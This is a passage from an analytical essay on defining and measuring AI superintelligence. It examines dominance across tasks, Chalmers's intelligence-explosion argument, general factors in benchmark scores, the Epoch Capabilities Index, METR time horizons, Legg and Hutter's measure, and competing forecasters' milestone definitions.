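A system can also dominate every individual human without being better than the best human at anything. Near the end of his post, Alexander says that even if true superintelligence is impossible, people will still face AI systems with the combined abilities of Einstein, Mozart and Machiavelli. If each of the three men scores 95 in his own field and 50 in the other two, none of them dominates another, but a system that scores 95 in all three fields dominates each of them. Most people would hesitate to call that system superintelligent, since it only equals the best human in each field, and the usual definition requires it to be *far* better.

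The phrase "far better" brings back some need for measurement. A system that scored 61 on every task would dominate the human in the table, but nobody would call it superintelligent. A definition has to specify how large the lead must be on each task. This requires a scale for each task, or at least some agreed sign of a large lead, such as winning 99 games out of 100, but not a scale common to all tasks.

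### Jagged systems and permitted exceptions

A small change in one score can end strict dominance. A system with scores of 99, 95 and 60 dominates the human in the table, but if its third score falls by one point, it dominates nobody. It would be unreasonable to say that this drop took the system from clearly more capable than a human to incomparable with one.

The philosopher Ruth Chang relies on a similar intuition in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the chaining argument. Chang asks how Mozart compares with Michelangelo in creativity. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. If a small difference in one respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including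 Michelangelo. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

Several philosophers have objected to the argument, and Alexander doesn't need it, because he is willing to leave Mozart and Einstein unranked. But anyone who shares Chang's intuition should think that one agent can be more capable than another without strictly dominating it. This matters because AI systems have so far had uneven abilities. If superintelligence required dominance, one odd weakness would disqualify a system that outperformed people at everything else, including the abilities that made it dangerous.

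Bostrom's "virtually all" allows for such weaknesses, but someone then has to decide which exceptions don't count. Suppose a definition requires a system to beat the best humans on 95% of tasks, and a system qualifies by doing so on 97 out of 100. A critic then divides each of the three remaining tasks into five narrower ones, and the system fails at all fifteen. The system now wins 97 of 112 tasks, or about 87%, so it no longer qualifies, even though its abilities haven't changed. Counting tasks therefore implicitly assigns them weights, which dominance avoided.

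Dividing tasks can also remove strict dominance. System X beat the human 70 to 60 on the third task. If that task has two equal parts, X might have scored 95 on one and 45 on the other while the human scored 60 on both, in which case X no longer dominates the human. If tasks are divided finely enough, almost any system will lose to some competitor on at least one of them, as Kelly's example of the acorn-hiding squirrel shows.

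Another way to relax dominance is to restrict the weights. In the table, Y beats the human under every weighting that gives the third task less than 63%. If no reasonable person would give that task so much weight, "Y is more capable than the human" is true on every reasonable weighting, despite Y's weakness. D'Ambrosio and Hedden similarly conclude that many ordinary adjectives have more than one admissible way of combining their dimensions, so comparisons are often vague. But a comparison can still be clear when every admissible method gives the same answer.

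Which weights are reasonable depends on the tasks. A weight of 63% on the third task is absurd if that task is a party game. It is much less absurd if the task is noticing that a long project has gone wrong, since failing at that could ruin work that depends on the other two. The defender has to argue for the list of tasks and for the limits on the weights, and critics may disagree with both. But this is an ordinary disagreement about what matters, and the two sides can have it only if they understand the comparison.

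### An intelligence explosion without intelligence

Even a clear comparison can be useless. Buses and barns are both larger than a human, and no government needs a policy covering all machines larger than a human. The parody shows that the objection proves too much, but it gives no reason to think that superintelligent systems would have anything important in common.

In *The singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) discusses the argument for an intelligence explosion, the runaway self-improvement that Chollet later called impossible. Chalmers recognises that many researchers doubt that there is any single thing called intelligence, or that the notion extends to machines. He therefore restates the argument without depending on the word "intelligence", using specific capacities that people can compare between systems.

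The restated argument uses two capacities. *G* is self-amplifying, which means that gains in G bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to create systems with G. *H* is any capacity that people care about and that rises with G. Chalmers suggests programming ability as a candidate for G and some specific reasoning ability for H. The argument then runs as follows:

1. People can create a system with more G than they have. Call the ratio between its G and theirs δ, which is greater than 1.
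2. Because that system has δ times as much G, it can create systems with at least δ times as much G as people could. Its successor therefore has at least δ² times the human level.
3. The same reasoning applies to each successor, so after *n* generations G is at least δⁿ times the human level.
4. Sufficiently high G brings any chosen level of H, so H eventually goes far beyond the human level too.

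If each generation improves on the last by 10%, G passes 100 times the human level after 49 generations. Chalmers adds the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops the systems from using their abilities to build successors. A war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to continue could stop them. He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, such as people or AI systems not wanting to build the next generation.

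The argument is valid, and it shows that the idea of an intelligence explosion does not require a general scale of intelligence. This matters for the forecasters because their story depends on AI systems getting better at AI research. They could state much of that story in terms of research ability and say which other abilities they expect to rise with it. Chalmers himself kept the convenient word "intelligence" in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on the article, where he still describes a singularity as a rapid increase to "intelligence of far greater than human levels".

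But the argument needs a scale for G that has meaningful ratios as well as an order, because it relies on the comparison "δ times as much". Chalmers admits that for any measure on which his original argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. The measure therefore has to reflect something people care about independently of the argument.

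The second step is more doubtful. Chalmers calls the assumption behind it a proportionality thesis, and says that diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind. Suppose the first generation improves by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5%, with the gain continuing to halve each time. G then never rises more than about 21% above the human level. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the hypothesis rests on implausible growth assumptions, and examines Chalmers's article as one of its defences. They disagree about how fast a capacity would grow, and neither position depends on intelligence having a single scale.

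The argument also requires that increases in G come with increases in H. Chalmers considers how far such correlations extend an open question. He finds it more plausible that a self-amplifying capacity would improve the ability to do science than the ability to be happy. He adds that the correlation need only hold within one type of system that people or their successors could build, and that G need only improve the ability to *create* systems with H. For example, a brilliant programmer with no gift for diplomacy might still write a program that negotiates well.

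In Chalmers's formal version, a high enough G must be able to produce any level of H, so H cannot have a ceiling. Accuracy at forecasting elections has a ceiling, because nobody can be right more than 100% of the time, and chance events probably keep the real limit lower. Chalmers also allows weaker versions, which a forecaster could use, in which G and H only have to reach some specified level. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction then amounts to a claim that election forecasting and persuasion, two of the capacities people worry about most, have ceilings close to what trained teams of people can already achieve.

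## Whether capability can be measured on one scale

In a footnote to his comparison of Mozart with a tree shrew in the AI Futures Project post, Alexander mentions that different abilities correlate in humans, and that there is "potentially something sort of like it" across language-model benchmarks. He gives this only one line, but researchers have collected a good deal of evidence on both points. If abilities do rise and fall together, one number could summarise much of what a system can do, and intelligence would be closer to having a single scale than Narayanan and Kapoor allow.

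### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on the others. He proposed that a single general factor, *g*, explained the pattern. Psychologists have since found the same correlations across many tests and populations. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores. General factors extracted from independently built sets of tests correlate with one another at above 0.95. The general factor also predicts educational attainment, job performance and health.

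The size of a general factor depends on how strongly the tests correlate. In the simplest case, each pair among *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, and the largest factor then accounts for this share of the variation:

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If every pair of 12 tests has a correlation of 0.5, the general factor (the first principal component) accounts for 6.5/12 of the variance, or about 54%. A large general factor therefore means that the tests are strongly correlated, but it doesn't show why.

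The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can produce a general factor without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, independent abilities and each test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests will share about 250, half of what each uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. Twelve such tests would give the 54% above, although this imaginary mind has no general ability. Another theory, mutualism, is that abilities help one another develop. For example, a large vocabulary makes it easier for a child to learn history. Krakauer therefore separates *g* as a well-established statistical regularity from the claim, still disputed by psychologists, that *g* is a single capacity that causes the correlations.

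A general factor also describes only differences within the group that took the tests. Nearly everyone can see the separate objects on a cluttered table, so this ability adds little to the differences between people, even though engineers found it extremely hard to give to machines. Because *g* describes differences between people, it can't be used to rank humans against bats or to predict which abilities would go together in an AI system. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but as the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, it would be a mistake to infer that they have the other abilities that accompany such scores in people.

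### General factors in benchmark scores

Researchers have repeated Spearman's analysis with AI models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. The largest sample comes from a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, which Kearns (2026) summarises in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Three studies from 2026 also report one dominant factor: *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* and a study by Krakauer. Zhu counts each configuration separately, so one model can appear several times with different reasoning settings.

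| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation the largest factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79.4% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These shares are larger than the human one, so Alexander was right to suspect a similar pattern in models. However, the studies are not fully independent, because Zhu and the neuropsychological study both used scores from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Krakauer's sample is also very small.

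Other researchers have found several factors. Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, from 29 models on 27 tasks, and Maimon and colleagues found eight in 2026, from 60 models on 44 benchmarks. Zhu points out that the count depends partly on the researcher's rule for which factors are large enough to keep. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that cover too few kinds of ability.

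Zhu also tested how much information a single number loses, and found that on this leaderboard it loses some but not much. He took four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools, hid the scores on one at a time, and predicted them from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation in the hidden ones, and three factors explained 81%. When Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well overall, the average predicted better than the three factors.

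### Why the scores rise together

A set of tests given to children aged three to sixteen would produce a large general factor, because older children are taller, run faster and know more words. This would not show that height improves vocabulary. A general factor among AI models may arise in the same way, since newer models tend to be better at nearly everything.

When Krakauer removed the trend over time from each benchmark, the largest factor explained 77% of the variation instead of 90%, and every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with so few models the true drop could be anywhere from zero to about 33 percentage points. Progress over time therefore probably explains part of the general factor, but most of it seems to remain among models of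 the same age. Those models may still resemble one another because companies train them on similar data and aim at the same benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on each one separately because customers want them all.

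Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found some evidence for the contingent world in its own data. The largest factor accounted for about half of the variation. A second, borderline factor separated models good at completing long tasks on computers from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. The models highest on this second factor were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic had concentrated on programming. If a single ability determined performance on every task, that work should have made Claude exceptional at mathematics too. But Epoch AI considers this weak evidence, and a better test would need a benchmark unlike anything developers had trained their models for.

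Krakauer suggests that the general factor may already be weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. The later group contained four models, so the decline could easily be due to chance.

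### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses the pattern to measure AI capability. Benchmarks soon become too easy, so old and new models have rarely been tested on the same ones. But if model A was tested on benchmarks 1 and 2, and model B on benchmarks 2 and 3, then benchmark 2 links them. With enough such links, a statistical model can place every AI model and every benchmark on one scale.

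The score of a model *m* on a benchmark *b* follows this formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a steepness of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. Ho and colleagues chose the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

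Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The highest score rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 147.1 in April 2025. *GPT-6 Astra* (Epoch AI, September 2026) gives OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, a score of 167. Epoch AI estimates that frontier scores have risen 14 points a year since September 2024.

The index predicts individual scores fairly well. *Messier* (2026) ranked 74 models using a separate set of benchmarks and got much the same order as Epoch AI, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Even so, Ho and colleagues write that a single number "of course" cannot cleanly capture a model's capabilities. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images. Splitting a benchmark in two also doubles its weight in the formula, the same problem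 that arises when counting tasks.

The index has no natural zero, so ratios between its scores are meaningless. GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, but that does not make GPT-5 15% more capable, just as a day at 30°C is not twice as hot as a day at 15°C. The index therefore cannot supply the ratios that Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion needs. It also does not place people on the scale, because Ho and colleagues fitted it only to AI models. To add people, they would have to assume that the same tests are hard for people and models.

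### METR's time horizon

METR, which evaluates AI models, uses a different single number, based on how long tasks take people. It times skilled humans on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how often a model completes each one. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March 2026, which METR explained in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

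*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. A model's horizon is the task length at which it starts to fail half the time, so estimating it requires enough tasks that are long enough to make the model fail. METR's set has few such tasks near its upper end, so one or two successes can change the estimate a lot. The warning does not imply that models have stopped improving.

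A time horizon has a natural zero, so a two-hour horizon is twice a one-hour horizon. But a model with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable in any other sense. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score matched the logarithm of the time horizon well, so a steady rise of 0.55 units a year in the score corresponds to the horizon growing nearly eightfold each year. Progress that is linear in the score is therefore exponential in the time horizon. Both measures could be sound, so anyone who claims that AI capability is growing exponentially has to name the measure.

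### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the fullest recent case against measuring capability on one scale. They consider a system generally intelligent to the extent that it can use information to reach many kinds of goal in many kinds of surroundings. General intelligence therefore comes in degrees, but along a huge number of dimensions. They argue that even if somebody listed every kind of task, weighted each one and combined a system's results into an intelligence level of 3.56, somebody else could always build an equally plausible model that gave a very different result.

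They expect AI to have what they call strange intelligence, which combines superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within one field, in patterns that no human shows. A brilliant system might make a mistake that few people would. They conclude that such a mistake does not show that the system lacks general intelligence, and that an excellent result on one kind of test does not show abilities beyond that test.

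Evidence from September 2026 fits this description. Noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog article, notes that in OpenAI's own tables Astra scored 97.6% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems but came last among the models compared on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The same tables ranked Astra fourth on the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3 of the index a few days later, Astra tied for first with Claude Fable 5.1. A model's overall ranking can evidently change within days even if the model does not.

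This matters most for claims that AI has reached human level. Bostrom describes machines reaching approximate parity with a human baseline and later with all of humanity combined. If a system is much better at some tasks than others, the date of parity depends on how the tasks are weighted, so two careful observers could place it years apart. Chilson and Schwitzgebel sound more like Alexander in extreme cases. They grant that chess programs are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric", a comparison that doesn't need an exact scale.

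### One model with two scores

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 raise a different difficulty, which is that a model's score can depend on the harness it is run with. The benchmark is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules players must work out, and humans can solve all of them. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026) reported two scores for Astra on the same day: 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed for managing what the model keeps in view as it works. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models.

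Narayanan and Kapoor regard capability as intrinsic to a system. If "the system" means the model alone, Astra's scores are a problem for this view, because a change of harness removed nearly all its failures. If it means the model together with its harness, the foundation tested two systems, each with its own capability. The second description is more useful, since people never use a model without some harness. It also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that human achievements depend heavily on tools.

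Measured capability can depend heavily on the test conditions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the length of task Astra can complete without writing out its reasoning at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. People also do worse at long multiplication without paper. Anyone who claims that a system outperforms the best humans should therefore state what software the system had and what tools the humans had. The need to state these conditions doesn't make the comparison meaningless, any more than recording wind assistance makes sprint times meaningless.

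### Legg and Hutter's measure

One formal definition does give every possible agent a single intelligence score. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). An agent π acts in an environment μ and receives rewards, and its intelligence is the sum of its expected rewards over all computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the environment. An environment that needs one more bit counts half as much, so simple environments dominate the total. This weighting is how Legg and Hutter avoid the "no free lunch" theorem, which applies only if every possible environment counts equally.

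The definition is clear, although nobody can calculate the score exactly because no general method finds the shortest program. But a program's length depends on the language it is written in, and the formula does not specify one. Suppose two agents differ in only two environments. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent B earns 0.3 and 0.8.

| | Program lengths | Weights | Agent A | Agent B |
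|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 3 bits, 5 bits | 1/8, 1/32 | 0.119 | 0.063 |
| Language 2 | 5 bits, 3 bits | 1/32, 1/8 | 0.053 | 0.109 |

A is more intelligent under the first language and B under the second. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter himself concluded that this problem makes the measure entirely subjective. They also proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments, because for any agent, however foolish, some environment rewards exactly what it does.

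That result shows that Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no neutral scale of intelligence exists, because even the most abstract one contains a choice of weights. Their opponents cannot avoid this choice by appealing to superiority at every conceivable task. They have to say which tasks count, and the obvious candidates are those that matter in the real world. But Legg and Hutter's formula is still a coherent definition once someone fixes the language. The difficulty with measuring intelligence on one scale is choosing among the many possible ways to do it.

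### What a general factor would add

The forecasters can define "superintelligence" without a general factor. A system that far outperformed the best humans at nearly every task that matters would be superintelligent even if its abilities were unrelated.

A general factor would help forecasters make predictions. In *AI 2027*, systems that become very good at AI research also become very good at politics, persuasion and planning. Chalmers's argument also depends on abilities rising together. In Epoch AI's deep world, forecasters could expect abilities to do so more or less automatically. They could also use a system's scores on harmless tasks to learn something about its skill at dangerous ones, which are hard to test safely.

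In the contingent world, each ability has to be improved separately. Epoch AI still sees no limit in principle to what developers could train models to do, given the data and computing power. The forecasters could reply that automated researchers would improve the abilities one by one too. But they would have to argue that the necessary training data exists for persuasion or statecraft as it does for programming, and the correlations between today's benchmarks are little evidence for that.

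## Definitions by what a system outcompetes people at

Forecasters don't need a general factor of intelligence, or any other common scale, if they define superintelligence by whether a system would outcompete people. In the fullest version of this definition, a system is superintelligent if it would beat the best people, and any organisation of them, at the work that decides economic and strategic outcomes.

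Kokotajlo and Lifland have defined the term in roughly this way, but they compare the system with individual people. The comparison with whole organisations comes from researchers at Google DeepMind. Alexander relies on extreme cases, such as Mozart and the tree shrew, and doesn't list contests. He comes closest in a passage of the AI Futures Project reply that names the AI companies, the government and the military as the most important users of AI.

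### Definitions in the debates

Kokotajlo gave his clearest spoken definition in a June 2025 debate with Narayanan. Narayanan had just said that he and Kapoor disputed the whole premise of superintelligence, because most tasks are like writing and few are like chess. Kokotajlo replied that he meant an AI agent "better than the best humans at every important or relevant cognitive task". The transcript in Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (2025) swaps the two speakers' names.

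Under this definition, a superintelligence needs only a tiny lead over the best humans. If nobody could ever write much better than the best human writers, a superintelligence could write very slightly better than they do and still qualify. Kokotajlo invited Narayanan to list all the domains he thought important and ask whether AI could be somewhat better than the best humans in all of them. This version defines superintelligence as outperforming people at every task on a list the critic chooses. It largely avoids the objection that superintelligence is impossible because human performance is already near the limit.

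Narayanan then asked why such a small lead would matter, since nobody would expect the economy to grow tenfold if people got a little better at something. For AI research, Kokotajlo's answer depended mostly on how fast the systems would run. For other fields, he pointed out that a few people in some professions work twice as fast as a typical professional, and the very best work four times as fast. When performance has such a long tail, he argued, it would be a strange coincidence if the best person seen so far were just below the limit of what is possible. If the top performers were bunched together, that would suggest they were close to a limit.

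Narayanan saw a tension between this reliance on AI that went far beyond the best humans and Kokotajlo's earlier concession that AI might be only slightly better than them at many tasks. Kokotajlo replied that it depends on the field. He thinks the best researchers are orders of magnitude more productive than typical ones, while the best plumber may be only twice as fast as a typical one, though he said that figure was a guess.

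That resolves the contradiction, but the argument from long tails is only suggestive. The best sprinters' times are bunched, yet cars go far faster, so bunching may show the limits of human bodies rather than of the task. A long tail may also come from something other than skill. For example, famous researchers attract better students and more money, which makes them even more productive.

Later in the debate, Kokotajlo added that the relevant tasks include operating autonomously as an agent, learning along the way and pursuing goals. A system that answered every question brilliantly but needed somebody to direct each project would therefore not be superintelligent. Narayanan remained sceptical, "for some definitions", that superintelligence would ever exist. He objected that Kokotajlo's definition compares AI with people who have no AI of their own, and that people can choose not to let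 AI systems act unsupervised, but he did not say the definition was meaningless.

Lifland and Kapoor had debated a month earlier, on 6 May. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish reports that Lifland expected an AI remote worker, far faster than a human one, in the near future. Kapoor expected people to keep the work of monitoring AI, while Lifland thought they would keep it only until AI systems became better at it. Both predictions are about whether people or AI systems do a job better, so the two men could disagree about them without a scale of intelligence. dkalish also reads Narayanan and Kapoor as rejecting the arrival of superintelligent models within a few years, but not necessarily the idea of such models, which is a milder position than the one the pair stated themselves that September.

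### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

The forecasters' written definitions are more exact. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a technical supplement to *AI 2027*, set out four milestones:

- A *superhuman coder* does the coding involved in AI research as well as the company's best coder, but much faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. It can carry out experiments but need not be able to choose them.
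- A *superhuman AI researcher* does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, again faster and in many copies.
- A *superintelligent AI researcher* is vastly better than the best human researchers at AI research.
- An *artificial superintelligence* is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

A company could check the first two definitions without any theory of intelligence, by seeing whether its work suffered when its human coders or researchers stopped contributing. The last two are harder to check because they contain the word "vastly".

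These definitions also make arrival dates much harder to forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need, with no help from AI and no extra computing power, to get from a superintelligent AI researcher to full superintelligence. Their median estimate was 95 years, with an 80% range of 2.4 years to a million years. They expected the step to actually take about five months, because AI would be doing the research.

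### Twice the gap

Kokotajlo and Lifland tried to make "vastly" precise. Under their definition, a superintelligence must exceed the best human professional in a field by twice as much as that professional exceeds the median one.

The idea is sensible, because it uses the differences between people to decide what counts as a large difference. But "twice as much" has no meaning until somebody chooses a unit. Suppose the median professional scores 1 on some task and the best scores 10. The rule then has at least four readings:

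| Meaning of "twice the gap" | Calculation | Score a superintelligence needs |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many points | 10 + (2 × 9) | 28 |
| Twice the ratio | 10 × (2 × 10) | 200 |
| Two more doublings | 10 × 10 × 2 × 2 | 400 |
| Twice the distance on a logarithmic scale | 10 × 10 × 10 | 1,000 |

If the median professional scores 1 and the best scores 10, the best leads by 9 points on a linear scale. A superintelligence must lead the best by twice that, 18 points, and so score 28. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps multiply the score by the same amount, the best professional is one factor of 10 above the median. A superintelligence must then be two factors of 10 above the best, and so score 1,000.

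Kokotajlo and Lifland name a unit for the superintelligent AI researcher but not for superintelligence itself. They say the gap is twice as large, on a logarithmic scale, as the gap between the median and the top researcher. But they also describe it as two doublings more than that gap, which gives 400 in this example. The two descriptions agree only if the top researcher is exactly four times as good as the median.

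Whether superintelligence is possible can even depend on the choice of unit. Suppose the median professional gets 40% of the answers right on a test and the best gets 80%. A superintelligence would have to beat the best by twice that 40-point gap, which would take an impossible score of 160%. If we count errors instead, the median professional gets 60% wrong and the best gets 20% wrong, a threefold improvement. Twice that distance on a logarithmic scale is a ninefold improvement, so a superintelligence would have to cut errors to about 2.2%, which may be difficult but is mathematically possible.

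This supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. The forecasters avoided a single scale for all tasks, but the April rule still needs a suitable scale for each task, and they had not supplied these scales.

### The December 2025 revision

The forecasters' organisation, the AI Futures Project, published revised milestones in its *AI Futures Model* on 30 December 2025. By then the forecasters had largely stopped using the term "AGI" in their own work because people define it so differently. They used it only as a loose name for the whole group of milestones.

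They also changed the unit of the gap to standard deviations, a measure of how widely a group is spread around its average. To decide whether a system is a superintelligent AI researcher, a forecaster would go through these steps:

1. Imagine an unlimited supply of people produced in the same way as the company's actual researchers, for instance on parallel Earths.
2. Find what percentage of them the system outperforms.
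3. Work out how many standard deviations above the median that percentage would be on a bell curve.
4. Check whether the system is at least twice as far above the best human researcher as that researcher is above the median.

To pass, a system must be three times as far above the median as the best human. If the best researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, the system must be 9 above it. On a bell curve, about one person in 740 is more than 3 standard deviations above the median, and about one in nine billion billion is more than 9 above.

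This removes the trouble with units. The method uses only how people and systems rank, so it doesn't matter whether a test reports points, errors or logarithms. The definition now has a clear meaning for any task on which people can be ranked, but it is almost impossible to apply. Nobody has met a researcher at 9 standard deviations, and nobody knows whether human ability follows a bell curve that far out. If human ability has an upper limit, any system above it outperforms 100% of the imaginary population, so its lead in standard deviations is infinite whether it is slightly better than the best possible human or a million times better.

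The revision added a milestone that is easier to test, the *top-human-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, a system counts as a TED-AI if, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It must be able to do any 10% of them at once using half of the country's AI computing power. A superintelligence would have to automate the same 95% of jobs and also exceed the best humans by the doubled gap.

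Kokotajlo's spoken definition is close to the TED-AI milestone because it requires only a slight lead over the best humans. His written definitions of superintelligence require far more. A critic could rightly object that the forecasters have used one word for two different thresholds. The difference matters because claims about limits on writing or election forecasting count heavily against the higher threshold but hardly at all against the lower one.

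### Organisations of experts

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, takes AGI to mean a system at about the level of the median human, and superintelligence to mean one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. It uses groups because a system could beat every individual scientist and still be worse than a large laboratory. The group may be whatever size works best, so a system can't qualify just because the group is too large to work well. The report uses Legg and Hutter's formal measure of intelligence as a loose guide, and both are among its writers.

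The human standard in such definitions keeps rising, because people become more capable as their technology improves. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence on any task by building one and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the human experts to the technology and written knowledge of 2010. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of these experts, well coordinated and working on a single problem for ten years, and it must finish at least about ten times sooner.

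They chose the size to match a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. This definition is the most demanding, and the clearest about what the humans may use. They do not claim that the threshold is sharp. They see machine intelligence as a continuum, on which the threshold's exact position matters less than the large difference between a system at the level of one person and one beyond a research field.

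### Humans in the cloud

The two sides' joint essay of November 2025 describes "strong AGI" as "humans in the cloud". According to Asterisk, such systems can learn, adapt, generalise to new situations, operate autonomously and coordinate with one another at least as well as top humans.

All six writers agreed that strong AGI, if developed and deployed within the next decade, "would not be a normal technology". Before strong AGI exists, when AI automates a task, the people who did it can usually move to another task, and some other part of the process becomes the bottleneck. Strong AGI would by definition learn and adapt at least as well as top humans, so it could move to the new task too, and do it faster and more cheaply.

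Set beside the other definitions, strong AGI has one of the lower thresholds:

| Definition | Whom the system must beat or match | Required lead | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in the Bankless debate | The best humans | Any | All relevant cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence, in Kokotajlo and Lifland | The best professional in each field | Twice the gap between best and median | Every cognitive task |
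| Superintelligence, in the AI Futures Project model | The best humans | Twice the gap, in standard deviations | 95% of US remote jobs |
| Superintelligence, in Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts with 2010 technology | Reliably better, and about ten times faster | Virtually all tasks |
| Strong AGI, in Asterisk | Top humans | None in quality, but faster and cheaper | Virtually everything humans can do |

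Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if strong AGI were deployed within a decade, their normal-technology view would have failed or stopped being useful, so they must have some idea of what would count as strong AGI. They also predict that for at least the next 50 years there will be many jobs in which humans outperform the best AI. That prediction makes sense only if people can compare humans with AI job by job, which is the kind of comparison the forecasters' definitions rely on.

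But the concession doesn't cover superintelligence in the stricter sense, because strong AGI only has to match top humans. Narayanan and Kapoor have not agreed that "far better than the best humans" has a clear meaning, or that anything could satisfy it. They also hold that strong AGI is a joint property of a system and its environment. They don't expect anyone to produce it in a laboratory by building larger models, because they think it would have to develop through long interaction with the real world. They picture a program together with a society that has reorganised itself around it. The forecasters may instead have in mind a program that a company finishes and then releases.

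Asterisk notes that other people call the same thing superintelligence, ASI, or just AGI. This usage hides the distinction the forecasters drew a month later between a TED-AI and a superintelligence.

### Who chooses the tasks

Each of these definitions needs a list of tasks, and the words "relevant", "important" and "virtually all" leave room for argument about what is on it. Kokotajlo's offer to let the critic write the list is a good answer in a debate, because Narayanan then can't complain that the forecasters picked the tasks AI is good at. But a critic could name so many obscure skills that no system would ever pass, and Kokotajlo would then have to argue that some of them are irrelevant.

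The list of American remote jobs is better in one respect because employers drew it up for their own purposes. It leaves out surgery and plumbing, which is reasonable for a test of cognitive ability. It also leaves out some work that decides strategic outcomes, since generals and heads of government do not usually work remotely.

The 95% figure also depends on how one counts jobs. A system that fails at 20 of 500 kinds of remote job passes if each kind counts equally, but it fails if kinds are weighted by their number of workers and those 20 employ 15% of all remote workers. The 5% that a system may fail at might also include AI research, which the forecasters' story depends on. The forecasters cover that case with separate milestones for coders and researchers. These seem to be better tests for their purposes, because a forecaster can judge whether AI will speed up AI research without knowing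 whether it can also do tax returns.

### Whether anyone could tell

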